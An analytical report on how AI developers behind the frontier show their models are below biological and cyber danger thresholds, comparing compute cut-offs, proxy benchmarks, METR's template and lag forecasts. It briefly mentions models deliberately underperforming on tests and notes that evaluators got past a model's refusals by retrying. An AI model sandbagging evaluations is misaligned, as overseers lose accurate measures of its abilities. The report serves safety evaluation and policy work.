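| 2 | Provided staff, tools and a budget | A report describing a testing team and its resources, a contract with outside testers, or released testing software | A governance committee, or a job advertisement |
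| 3 | Run tests on its own models | Documentation from the company or its testers that names the model version, the test and the date | A ranking of other developers' models, or a stranger's test of weights the company published |
| 4 | Reported results | Scores, the method behind them, and a comparison with a threshold or with human performance | A sentence saying that tests found no serious risk |
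| 5 | Changed a decision because of a result | A dated account that connects a particular result to a delay, a new safeguard or a cancelled release | A statement that the company takes test results into account |

Capability testing has spread to a company that reaches level 3, because that is the first level at which the company has tested its models. A written framework and a budget are preparation for testing. The levels don't have to come in order. A research group might test its models for years without publishing a framework, and testing would still have spread to it.

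Outsiders can't distinguish a company that tests but publishes nothing from one that doesn't test. A company may have a legitimate reason not to publish, since the Seoul commitments make an exception for sensitive information. An outside tester can help by confirming that it tested a particular model, even if it doesn't publish the scores. Without such confirmation, an observer can say only that there is no public evidence of testing, not that the company hasn't tested.

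Level 5 is a fair standard only when a test result gives a company reason to act. Several leading developers reached it in 2025, after inconclusive tests. A company with weak models may test them thoroughly, get low scores, and release them as planned. That would be the right decision and should not count against the company.

A test gives evidence about one model at one time. If a company tests a model but not its successor, that is closer to what Rogers calls discontinuance than to a lasting practice. Dates also help show what caused the testing. Diffusion means that a practice reached the company from elsewhere through some channel, such as METR's advice to G42. If a company was already running dangerous capability tests before it signed the Seoul commitments, its tests are real, but the commitments did not start them.

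### Does a rule about when to test count as testing?

Developers with weak models may say that their framework did not require them to test. People disagree about whether such a company has adopted capability testing.

Suppose a company called Larkfield trains a general-purpose language model and sells it for answering customers' emails. Its framework commits it to running biological and cyber tests once a model comes within ten points of the world's best on a named general benchmark. Larkfield's model scores 58 and the best model scores 84. Larkfield publishes both scores, says its model is too weak to pose a severe risk, and runs no dangerous capability test.

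Larkfield's defenders would say that a rule to test only under certain conditions is already an adopted practice. A clinic that screens everyone over fifty for a disease is following its rule when it doesn't screen a thirty-year-old. Larkfield compared a measurement with a threshold it had set in advance and did what its rule required. It also had a real chance of losing the exemption, since a score of 75 would have triggered the tests.

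Critics would answer that nobody at Larkfield has run a dangerous capability test. Its staff have never tried to draw out a model's full abilities, or had to decide whether a low score came from a weak model or from too little effort in testing. If the next model scores 80, they will have to learn this in the weeks before a launch, when the pressure to release is strongest. The clinic is different because its staff screen other patients every week and know how to do it.

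Larkfield's defenders and critics disagree about whether the innovation that should have spread is a rule for deciding when to test or the test itself. Larkfield has adopted and used the rule, but it has only written about the test. The critics have the better case on whether the ability to test has spread, so Larkfield is at level 1. Its defenders are right that it has done more than a company that only writes "our models are not frontier models". Outsiders can check Larkfield's reasoning, which is also a sign that somebody there reads the framework and applies it.

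If Larkfield had hired outside testers to start work as soon as a model met the condition, it would be at level 2. The complaint about starting from nothing would then be much weaker, because small companies don't need all the expertise in-house. If Larkfield instead retrained the model on a large collection of virology papers, the general score might stay at 58 while the model became much more useful to somebody growing a virus, and the rule would still not require a test. Larkfield would have followed its policy fully and missed the danger, which is Bromley and Powell's gap between means and ends. Larkfield also more or less guessed when it chose ten points, whereas a clinic can base its age limit on records of who falls ill.

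Larkfield could also spend an afternoon running a public set of questions about hazardous biology on its model. That would barely bring it to level 3, but it would begin to teach its staff how such tests work. Because this first step takes so little effort, a company with a general-purpose model has little excuse for relying on an exemption alone.

### When the practice does not apply

Some companies have no model that dangerous capability tests are meant for, and they should be recorded as "not applicable" rather than as adopters or rejectors. Rogers measures the rate of adoption as the share of a social system's members who take up an innovation in a given time, so a fair rate depends on counting the right members. He doesn't discuss members who have no use for the innovation, but his definitions suggest how to treat them. He defines rejection as a decision not to adopt, and an Iowa farmer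 who raises only pigs has never had to decide whether to plant hybrid corn. That farmer hasn't rejected hybrid corn, and praising it at a meeting wouldn't make him an adopter.

A company whose only AI removes background noise from phone calls has nothing to test for help with biological weapons, so the lack of a test doesn't mean it refused to test. Signing the Seoul commitments and publishing a framework doesn't make it an adopter of testing either. Observers calculating the share of companies that test should leave it out of both the number that test and the total.

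It is harder to decide which companies capability testing should apply to. The Seoul definition of frontier AI would exclude almost every company behind the frontier, which is too generous because a model could fall outside the definition without becoming any less dangerous. A more useful rule is that testing applies to any company that has trained or substantially retrained a general-purpose model, or that builds specialised models in a hazardous field, such as the biological design tools that G42 mentioned in its framework. Outsiders can usually tell from a company's product documentation whether the rule covers it.

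This rule covers Naver's HyperCLOVA X, IBM's Granite models and Larkfield's email assistant. It excludes much of the AI on Samsung's phones, although it would cover a general-purpose language model from Samsung. It will also cover a few small models that could not help anyone do serious harm, but their developers can deal with that by running a cheap test and publishing the score.

"Not applicable" is easy to abuse if companies can apply the label to themselves. It should rest on a statement that outsiders can check, such as that the company had trained no general-purpose model by a given date, and it should expire the day the company trains one. A company that has such a model, publishes no tests and gives no reason has not shown that testing doesn't apply to it. It has refused, in Rogers's sense, only if it decided against testing. Observers should record that they found no evidence of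 testing, and leave open whether the company refused, forgot or tested in private.

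## How can a developer show that its model is below a danger threshold?

A developer that claims its model is below a danger threshold is claiming that the model lacks an ability. This is harder to support than a claim that the model has the ability, because a model's failure on a test is weak evidence if the testers didn't try hard to get it to succeed. Developers support below-threshold claims in five main ways, ranging from a plain statement to weeks of work with outside experts. The ways that take the least effort don't involve the model at all.

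### Saying so

A developer can easily state that its model is too weak to be dangerous, but outsiders can't check this claim, and possibly nobody at the company knows whether it is true.

The statement is better if the developer gives a reason. xAI (2025) wrote in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 that, based on its assessments so far, its models did not substantially increase the risk from nuclear and radiological weapons. It was reasonably confident that the models had not trained on secret nuclear information, and it noted that governments strictly control the materials. But xAI wrote in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a summary of test results with the same date, that it does not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities. Its assessments apparently consisted of arguments about the world rather than tests of Grok.

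The argument may well be right, because somebody who can't get enriched uranium can't build a nuclear bomb, however good the advice. But the argument depends on strict control of materials, so it doesn't apply to hacking, where an attacker needs little more than a computer.

### Counting training compute

A developer can also argue from the amount of computing used to train the model. More computing generally produces a more capable model, so the developer sets a cut-off in floating-point operations (individual calculations) and exempts every model below it from testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes this as one way for companies with many research groups to decide which training runs deserve attention. It makes an exception for specialised models, such as those trained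 mainly on biological sequences. The developer can calculate the total from its own records of hardware and training time, which is also why some laws use compute cut-offs.

A compute cut-off fails because computing power is only an input, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. A company can start from a stronger developer's published weights and use very little computing power of its own. It can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. xAI wrote in its August 2025 framework that distilling a model's reasoning can reproduce advanced capabilities quickly, with far less computing power than the original needed. Companies behind the frontier are the most likely to fall below a compute cut-off, but they also have the most to gain from these shortcuts, so the cut-off is least reliable for them.

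### Comparing the model with a stronger one

A developer behind the frontier can compare its model with a stronger one that someone has already tested and judged safe. If its model consistently scores lower on the same benchmarks, the developer can conclude that its model is safe too. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment, and G42's rule for presuming that a model is below its thresholds is an example.

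The benchmarks are mostly automated, so a developer can finish them in days, and an engineer who can run standard evaluation software could do most of the work. The Forum considers this method usually sufficient for models below the frontier.

The engineer still has to make the comparison fair. Both models need the same style of prompt, because a model that reasons step by step may score much higher than one that has to answer immediately. The engineer must also check that the test questions weren't in the training data, and that a low score doesn't come from refusals or from a model deliberately underperforming. The Forum warns that developers often score the same benchmark in different ways, so reusing a rival's published score is risky.

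Even a fair comparison can mislead, because the weaker model may be better in one narrow field or have a new ability that the benchmarks don't cover. For instance, a model that could interpret photographs of laboratory work might help a novice in ways that its score on written questions would not reveal. The Forum therefore recommends that subject experts look at qualitatively new abilities, even if the model appears weaker on traditional tests.

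The comparison also depends on why the stronger model was considered safe. If its developer judged it safe without any safeguards, every weaker model should be safe as well. If the developer released it only behind filters and monitoring, a weaker model without those protections could still be dangerous. Leading developers began adding such safeguards as a precaution in 2025, so being weaker than the best model on the market no longer supports a claim that a model is below the threshold. Its developer has to compare it with an older model that was judged safe without safeguards.

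A developer cannot show that its model is below a capability threshold by arguing that stronger models are already available, because a model could add almost no risk to what already exists and still be far above the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this added risk "marginal risk" and contrasts it with a fixed historical baseline. The marginal approach adapts to circumstances, but it allows "risk creep", in which each developer adds a little to a rising total.

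### Proxy benchmarks

A developer can compare its model's score with a fixed threshold, such as the average score of human experts, instead of with another model's score.

xAI's August 2025 framework describes four proxy benchmarks. In BioLP-Bench, the model reads a laboratory protocol into which somebody has inserted one fatal mistake, and has to find the mistake without a list of possible answers. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions about practical laboratory skills, which dozens of expert virologists contributed. The other two are WMDP, which is multiple-choice, and Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level "capture the flag" exercises.

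Running these tests takes about as much skill as a relative assessment, since the virologists have already written the questions. Choosing the cutoff score takes more skill, because someone must judge how a score relates to a person's chances of making a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers often don't examine whether their benchmarks are valid. "Capture the flag" exercises, for example, reproduce only part of a real cyberattack.

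Grok 4's results show how hard such scores are to interpret. With safeguards removed, the version xAI sells to software developers scored 60% on the written part of VCT, compared with 22.1% for human experts, and 47% on BioLP-Bench, compared with 38.4%. xAI called this performance superhuman and added filters against biological and chemical weapons requests. It also wrote that a high score means a greater capability to enable weapons development but "not necessarily increased risk". In cyber security, Grok 4 solved 43% of Cybench tasks without guidance, but outside testers found it weaker than a human professional at carrying out complete attacks.

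A high proxy score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, but when a developer claims its model is below a threshold, the worse error is a low score from a dangerous model. This can happen if elicitation is weak or the benchmark leaves out the skill that matters. For example, xAI used only the text questions in VCT, which was designed to include images. A low score on those questions would provide little evidence about how well a model could diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph.

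### Testing the tasks themselves

In a direct test, testers start from a harm and ask experts which tasks an attacker would have to complete to cause it. They then try to get the model to complete those tasks or help a person do so. If the model can't manage a necessary step despite the testers' serious efforts, it probably lacks the dangerous ability.

The Frontier Model Forum describes two versions. In a bottleneck assessment, testers examine a single step that currently stops most attackers, such as delicate laboratory work. A threat simulation covers a long stretch of the attack, for instance in a trial that compares novices with and without the model.

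Bottleneck assessments and threat simulations both need much more elicitation than a benchmark. Testers must consider what a motivated attacker could do with the model, so developers often keep a special version that rarely refuses, and sometimes train it further in the dangerous field. Developers also need experts in that field, whom a small company would probably have to hire. A bottleneck assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold. Threat simulations are so expensive that the Forum doubts developers can run them for every model. It suggests using them periodically to estimate the risk from AI in general, then applying the results to representative models.

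Direct tests can still miss a danger. The experts may have chosen the wrong bottleneck, or better tools may appear after the test. An attacker can also combine two models, using one for ideas and another for practical details, when neither could do the whole job. And a trial with too few participants may fail to detect a real effect.

Governments sometimes directly test models that others have developed. NIST, the US standards institute, tested how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could write software exploits. It reports that the model achieved "arbitrary code execution" in 0 of 41 samples, while the models best at hacking achieved it in 20 of 41 on average. This is the most severe outcome for an exploit because it lets an attacker take over the target. NIST also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack across about 20 machines in a company network, which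 would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

Zero successes in 41 samples is strong evidence, but it doesn't rule out a low success rate. If the samples were independent attempts at similar tasks, a model with a true success rate of 7% would still fail all of them about one time in twenty (0.93^41 ≈ 0.05). That rate might be enough for an attacker who can retry all day. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, testers would need about 300 failures in a row.

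### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

Most companies behind the frontier can't afford to test every model directly and arguably don't need to. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for such companies, with blanks to fill in and many details that are only illustrative. It combines cheap benchmarks with a rule for when those benchmarks are no longer enough.

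A company using the template first sets a general capability threshold. It chooses several standard benchmarks, such as MMLU (general knowledge), MATH (mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks), and sets a score for each that is conservatively below the best models of early 2024. Its model must stay below every score. This step assumes that a model generally weaker than the models of early 2024 is unlikely to have dangerous abilities that those models lacked, and it involves no weapons-related testing.

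The company then sets pre-hazard thresholds on easy-to-run tests that are more closely related to the dangers. For weapons, METR suggests BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory protocols. For hacking, it suggests eyeballvul, which measures how well a model finds vulnerabilities in code, and for automating AI research, it suggests LiveCodeBench, a programming test. These thresholds should be significantly below the scores of both human experts and the reference models that METR lists. The model again has to stay below all the thresholds.

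A model specially trained on biological data doesn't qualify for the lighter treatment, whatever its scores. Larkfield, the invented company from the earlier example, could retrain its email assistant on virology papers without triggering its ten-point rule, but METR's exclusion would still apply. The draft is inconsistent, because its introduction also excludes models specially trained on chemical data, while its working instructions mention only biology. A company should adopt the broader version. METR also warns that tools for designing biological molecules may need measures that the template doesn't contain.

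While its models are still below the danger thresholds, the company forecasts when they will cross them. It measures how test scores rise with training compute and estimates how much more compute a model would need to reach each threshold. The person in charge shares these forecasts with the chief executive and the rest of the company so that nobody is surprised.

Every three to six months, the company reports its scores and forecasts to an outside auditor. It also publishes the scores when it releases a model. The auditor sees only what the company sends, but it would notice if a forecast changed abruptly or a report did not arrive.

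Once a model reaches any threshold, the responsible person notifies the chief executive, the auditor and the staff, and the company's "Frontier Measures" take effect immediately. The company must investigate whether the model can do tasks that a dangerous capability requires. It must try as hard as an attacker with the full model weights might, including by training the model to attempt harmful tasks. It writes a report on which abilities the model lacks and how much further the company can safely scale up training. An internal committee and an outside organisation review the report and make the final decision.

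The company can't release the model until it has confirmed that its security is good enough for the model's capabilities. If it can't confirm this within four weeks of starting the tests, it must stop frontier development until it can. It repeats the full process whenever effective training compute has grown fourfold, and at least every six months.

METR offers a way to reduce costs even at this stage. The company may sometimes argue that its model lacks a capability by comparing it with another model that somebody has already tested and reported on. This is again a relative capability assessment, but now an outsider has to accept the argument.

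### A worked example

Suppose Larkfield drops its ten-point rule and fills in METR's template instead. METR's reference scores for ProtocolQA are 79% for human experts and 57.4% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in May 2024. For BioLP-Bench, they are 38.4% for experts and 20% for GPT-4o. Larkfield sets its lines at 45% and 15%, well below GPT-4o's scores and far below the experts'. It chooses the other lines in the same way.

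| Test | Reference score from METR's template | Larkfield's line | First model | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.7% (GPT-4o) | 80% | 71% | 77% |
| MATH | 76.6% (GPT-4o) | 70% | 52% | 66% |
| ProtocolQA | 57.4% (GPT-4o) | 45% | 34% | 43% |
| BioLP-Bench | 20% (GPT-4o) | 15% | 7% | **17%** |
| eyeballvul | 14.1% (Claude 3 Opus) | 10% | 3% | 6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 40% | 22% | 33% |

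The first model passes, but Larkfield should still check whether luck could explain the result. If each biology test had 100 questions, a score of 34% would have a margin of error of about nine points, so the model's real ability might be as high as 43%, which is still below the line. On BioLP-Bench the margin is about five points, so the upper limit is 12%. METR's template doesn't require this calculation, but conservative lines allow for this kind of error.

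Larkfield now forecasts how much more compute it would take for its model to reach the 15% threshold. A smaller trial version, trained with a quarter of the compute, scored 4% on BioLP-Bench, and the full version scored 7%. If every fourfold increase in compute adds three points, gaining the remaining eight would take 8 ÷ 3, or about 2.7, fourfold increases, which multiply to roughly 40 times the compute. Larkfield sends the forecast and the scores to its auditor, and Larkfield and the auditor both expect the threshold to be far away.

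The successor uses only four times the compute, so the forecast for its BioLP-Bench score is 10%. It scores 13% with plain prompts, and Larkfield might have stopped testing there. But the template allows for better prompting, and the model scores 17% when the testers ask it to reason step by step before answering. The forecast was too low because Larkfield had also improved its methods for training the finished model, which a curve based on compute alone couldn't capture.

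This score alone triggers the full tests, even though the successor is below every other line. The successor's ProtocolQA score should also worry Larkfield, since 43% is within the margin of error of 45%.

The successor probably can't help anybody make a weapon, since it is weaker than GPT-4o on every test in the table and much weaker than a human expert. Crossing the line only means that it no longer qualifies for an exemption. Larkfield could argue in its report that the model is safe because it is weaker than GPT-4o, which OpenAI tested, and an outside reviewer might agree. Otherwise, Larkfield will need to test the model on tasks that a weapon-maker would have to complete.

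The example also shows that METR's template, unlike Larkfield's old rule, uses lines that don't move with the world's best model. Under these lines, a company whose best model today only matched GPT-4o would have to start full testing, however far behind the frontier it was.

### Newer scores than METR's

METR's reference scores all come from 2024 models, and the best models have improved a lot since. On BioLP-Bench, the highest score in the template is 33%, by OpenAI's o1. Grok 4 scored 47% in August 2025, above METR's figure for the average expert. On ProtocolQA, OpenAI's o1-preview had already reached 73.1% in 2024, six points below the experts.

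Some of the tests have also been dropped or changed. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) list no BioLP-Bench result, and they report scores on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, in which the model writes its own answer. Those scores can't be compared with METR's figures for the multiple-choice version. For cyber security, xAI now reports scores on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Grok 4.5 scored 80.4% in July 2026, close to the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the 83.6% of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

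A company that adopts the template now can still use the old lines, because a model that scores 7% on BioLP-Bench is as weak as it would have been in 2024. It should not replace them with newer reference scores. Larkfield set its BioLP-Bench line at three quarters of GPT-4o's score. Doing the same with Grok 4 would raise the line from 15% to 35%, close to the level of an expert, and exempt much more capable models without any new evidence that this was safe.

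### Magic's trigger and xAI's statement

Magic and xAI have published below-threshold rules that rest on very different evidence.

A score above 50% on LiveCodeBench triggers Magic's duty to test. METR quotes Magic's promise to develop detailed dangerous capability evaluations before it deploys "frontier coding models". Magic is concerned about cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and, potentially, biological weapons.

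The trigger is easy to apply and check, at least once Magic has released a model. But the 50% threshold is slightly above the 48.8% that METR's template lists for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best coding models of mid-2024. METR tells companies to set their thresholds well below the reference models' scores, yet a Magic model could have matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score without triggering anything. A coding score is also weak evidence of a model's abilities in biology. Magic promised to develop dangerous capability tests before deploying frontier coding models, so it could stay below the threshold without having any such tests. LiveCodeBench scores also depend on which months the problems come from, so the trigger is precise only if Magic fixes the period.

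xAI's claim that its models were below a human professional was about hacking itself. The outside testers had used tasks in which an attacker must find many vulnerabilities and use them in sequence. On that basis xAI left hacking to its basic refusal policy, under which its models decline requests that show a clear intent to commit serious crimes, without the special filters that it had added for biological and chemical weapons.

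Outside testing on realistic tasks is much better evidence than a coding score. But xAI didn't name the testers, publish their scores, or explain what kind of professional they had in mind. As a result, outsiders can check Magic's coding score more easily, even though it is weaker evidence.

xAI no longer makes the claim. It kept the sentence in its framework of 30 December 2025, where xAI (2025) still wrote of its "current models", although neither version gives a date for the tests. The sentence is missing from the version of 30 June 2026. There, xAI (2026) writes that frontier models in general can already provide "meaningful uplift" in reconnaissance, developing exploits and carrying out attacks, and it promises filters and monitoring as well as refusals. xAI doesn't explain the change, but stronger models are the obvious reason. In the Grok 4.5 card it says only that the model's cyber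 capability is most useful for defence, "rather than carrying out end-to-end attacks". It no longer compares its model with a human professional, so there is no stated level for the model to be below.

xAI's other numerical limits were weaker than they looked. In both 2025 versions it promised to deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A very capable model can meet that limit by refusing. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical blog post, complains that an earlier draft had thresholds for evaluation results and that the August 2025 policy dropped them. METR nevertheless counts xAI among the nine companies whose frameworks contain capability thresholds. The critics have the better reading of the biology limit, because it measures how well a safeguard works and can't support a below-threshold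 claim.

### Which claims require an ability to test?

A company can say without evidence that its model is below a danger threshold, or point to its training compute, without involving anyone who has run a dangerous capability test. A trigger based on a general benchmark, like Magic's, isn't much different. Every serious developer already runs such benchmarks to improve and advertise its models, so the company learns nothing new about testing for danger until a model reaches the trigger.

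Relative assessments are a harder case because they rely on another organisation's testing. A company that compares only general scores adds no dangerous capability testing of its own. If it runs hazard-related tests such as BioLP-Bench on its own model and publishes the results, it has done a small amount, enough to reach the third of the five levels of evidence. METR's template requires this from the start and adds an outside auditor. Running these tests also prepares the company for harder work later, although a company that stays below its lines might not do that work for years.

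Direct tests always require the capacity to run them, which a company can have in-house or pay for. xAI's statement relied on such tests, even if outside testers supplied the skill.

A below-threshold claim can therefore be true without showing that the ability to test has spread. If a dozen companies correctly argued that their models were weaker than one that OpenAI had cleared, all their claims would depend on OpenAI's testing. If OpenAI had made a mistake, none of them could find it.

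## How long does a below-threshold claim stay true?

A below-threshold claim about one model can stay true for years, because the model doesn't learn anything new after its release. The claim may turn out to be false if somebody finds better prompts, connects the model to better tools or trains it further. But developers often make the claim about "our models", as xAI did about hacking, which also covers future releases. This broader claim becomes false when one of the company's new models reaches the threshold, and a company behind the frontier can estimate when that will happen.

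### The calculation

If the leading models reach a threshold at date T, and a company's best model is always as capable as the leading models were L months earlier, the company's model reaches the threshold at T + L.

A company that is always a year behind the frontier can therefore truthfully write "our models are not frontier models" every year, while still crossing each threshold a year after the leaders. The duties in the Seoul commitments would never apply to it.

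For biological and chemical weapons, July 2025 is a reasonable starting date. That month, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can research a question on the web and operate a computer. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, it was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" in this area, the level at which a model gives a novice meaningful help.

The best estimates of the lag are for open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculated in May 2026 that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek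 V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind on cyberattacks. Zhipu.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, signed the Seoul commitments. Most other signatories behind the frontier are probably further back, so the table includes longer lags.

| Lag | Company reaches the leaders' level of July 2025 | Company should start preparing tests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | November 2025 | July 2025 |
| 12 months | July 2026 | January 2026 |
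| 24 months | July 2027 | October 2026 |

The last column assumes that the lag could be a quarter shorter than the company thinks and that preparing the tests takes three months. Both numbers are invented, but three months is not a long estimate, since G42 gave itself six months for the first phase of its framework alone.

The formula also assumes a constant lag, but the lag changes. Epoch's estimate of the general lag was about three months in October 2025 and later rose slightly. AISI found that the lag on cyberattacks was six to ten months through most of 2025 and then narrowed. If a company was twelve months behind in July 2025 and gains one month on the leaders every three months, it crosses the threshold after m months, where m = 12 − m/3. That gives m = 9, so it crosses in April 2026 instead of July 2026.

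Epoch's scores allow a rough check of the formula. According to the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scores 150.0 on Epoch's index, so with a four-month lag, followers would match it in December. Kimi K2.5, released by Moonshot AI in January 2026, scored 148.2, and its successor scored 151.6 in April. Moonshot needed about eight months, although each score has a margin of error of several points and the true difference could be smaller.

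The prediction was too early partly because of how researchers measure lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts back from a new open model to the date when a closed model first scored at least as high. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi K2.6's score five months before, so the measured lag is at most about five months. But the leading score had jumped from 150.0 to 153.5, and Kimi K2.6 landed in between. When the leaders improve in jumps, the published lag is shorter than the time a follower takes to reach a particular level. T + L will then tend to give a date that is too early, which is safer than one that is too late.

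### What OpenAI's label meant

OpenAI's July 2025 decision was a precaution. According to its *ChatGPT agent system card*, the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. So in July 2025 OpenAI could no longer rule out that its models had crossed the threshold, but they may have actually crossed it later.

A company that reaches the same level at T + L also can no longer argue that its model is weaker than one somebody has cleared, so its claim loses its support while it is still true.

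The label could also have come too late. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first reached AISI's expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. Such questions are only a proxy, but if a regulator treated reaching the baseline as crossing the threshold, every date in the table would move at least six months earlier.

### General ability and dangerous ability

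Epoch's four-month figure measures general ability, and a company's lag on a dangerous task may be quite different. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, so its figure of four to seven months is not direct evidence about biology.

The lag varies even between cyber tests. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a frontier model for cyberattacks even when it was new, so the range of four to seven months understates DeepSeek's lag. But AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' full capabilities,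 so it probably underestimated both slightly.

A newer estimate, from October 2026, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tests. Public benchmarks may also make followers in general look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Doubling Epoch's four-month estimate would move the first date in the table from November 2025 to March 2026.

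### Where the four companies stand

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index of general ability that has included models from Naver and IBM. It keeps replacing the tests in the index, so only scores from the same version are comparable. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Inference AI Model Listed on Global Benchmark* reported a score for HyperCLOVA X SEED Think, a Naver model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Later scores for that model and for IBM's Granite 4.1 come from copies of the index in Dataconomy's *HyperCLOVA X SEED Think (32B)* and Design for Online's *Granite 4.1 30B* (2026). The last row of the table shows how much the leaders have improved since 2024, as measured by Epoch's index.

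| Model | Index and date | Score | A leading model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver HyperCLOVA X SEED Think 32B | Artificial Analysis, December 2025 | 44 | 73 (Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) |
| The same Naver model | Artificial Analysis, March 2026 | 23.7 | 51 (GPT-5.2) |
| IBM Granite 4.1 30B | Artificial Analysis, May 2026 | 14.7 | 51 (GPT-5.2) |
| OpenAI GPT-4o, November 2024 version | Epoch | 129.4 | 159.4 (GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026) |

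GPT-5.2's score of 51 comes from *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, which describes version 4.0 of the index. The Naver and IBM scores next to it probably come from the same version. Naver's model fell from 60% of the leader's score to 46% when harder tests replaced some of the old ones.

IBM's newer Granite 4.2 8B, released in August 2026, scores 5 on a later version of the index, where the median for comparable models is 10, according to Artificial Analysis' *Granite 4.2 8B*. LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as the leader in autumn 2026, at 59.4, but doesn't state which version of the index it uses. The larger Granite 4.2 30B has no score. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Granite 4.2 30B* notes only that the model has no public API, an online service through which testers could use it.

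These scores don't convert directly into months, but one programming test gives a rough upper limit on Naver's lag. Dataconomy lists the Naver model's LiveCodeBench result as "629%", evidently a misprint for 62.9%. METR's reference score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, is 48.8%. If the two results are comparable, Naver trailed by at most about 18 months in programming. With the same lag in biology, it would reach the leaders' July 2025 level by January 2027. The comparison is shaky because LiveCodeBench changes its problems over time and the lag in biology may differ. Still, this result alone would probably have triggered full testing under METR's template.

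IBM's Granite 4.1 scored well below Naver's model, so IBM is probably further behind, and July 2027 may be too early for it.

The Artificial Analysis index is a poor measure of how far Samsung and G42 lag behind the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as mainly an English-language suite, while G42's framework allows for models built for Arabic or Hindi. Samsung's on-device models are hard to compare with chatbots that run in data centres. Unless these companies publish results that outsiders can compare with other developers', their lag should be treated as unknown rather than large.

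### What can shorten the lag suddenly

A company two years behind can catch up in weeks by changing how it builds its models, most quickly by starting from another company's open weights. Suppose the company is due to reach the July 2025 frontier level in July 2027. In autumn 2026 it replaces its own model with an open-weight one that is six months behind the leaders, and trains it further in Korean or Arabic. Models six months behind reached the July 2025 level in January 2026, so the company's below-threshold claim stops being true the day it switches.

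The company would also inherit whatever dangerous skills the original model had. Epoch found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The original developer's refusal training would offer little protection. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some cyber tasks, AISI got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

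Distillation from a stronger model has a less predictable effect because the new model may not learn every skill equally well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak hacking results. If that is right, a distilled model could match the stronger model on general benchmarks long before it became as dangerous, so judging it by its general score would overstate the danger.

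Specialised training data causes the opposite error. Training on its virology papers, for instance, could shorten Larkfield's lag in biology by a year or more. None of the nine tests in version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis' index measures dangerous capabilities, so a company watching only that index could miss the change.

Even without these shortcuts, a lag can shrink quickly. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, describes Motif, a Korean startup with fewer than 30 people and $17 million in funding. Motif's first model had only 2.6 billion parameters. About a year later, its Motif 3 was the best Korean model on Artificial Analysis' index and ranked ahead of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

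### The case for not testing weak models

Many models will probably never come near a threshold, and a developer has good reasons not to test them. IBM's 8B Granite model scores half the median for its class. An attacker can download GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are much more capable and cost little to run. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek. An attacker with those options would have no reason to choose Granite, so testing it would be unlikely to prevent any harm, and the testers could spend their time on a model where the answer is uncertain. However, this doesn't show that Granite is below a threshold.

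Memory also limits how large a phone model can be, and so what it can do. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, a model with 3 billion parameters needs 1.5 gigabytes of memory. One with 27 billion needs 13.5 gigabytes, which is more than most phones can spare. Samsung also has little reason to train these models on pathogens or hacking, because its customers want summaries and translations.

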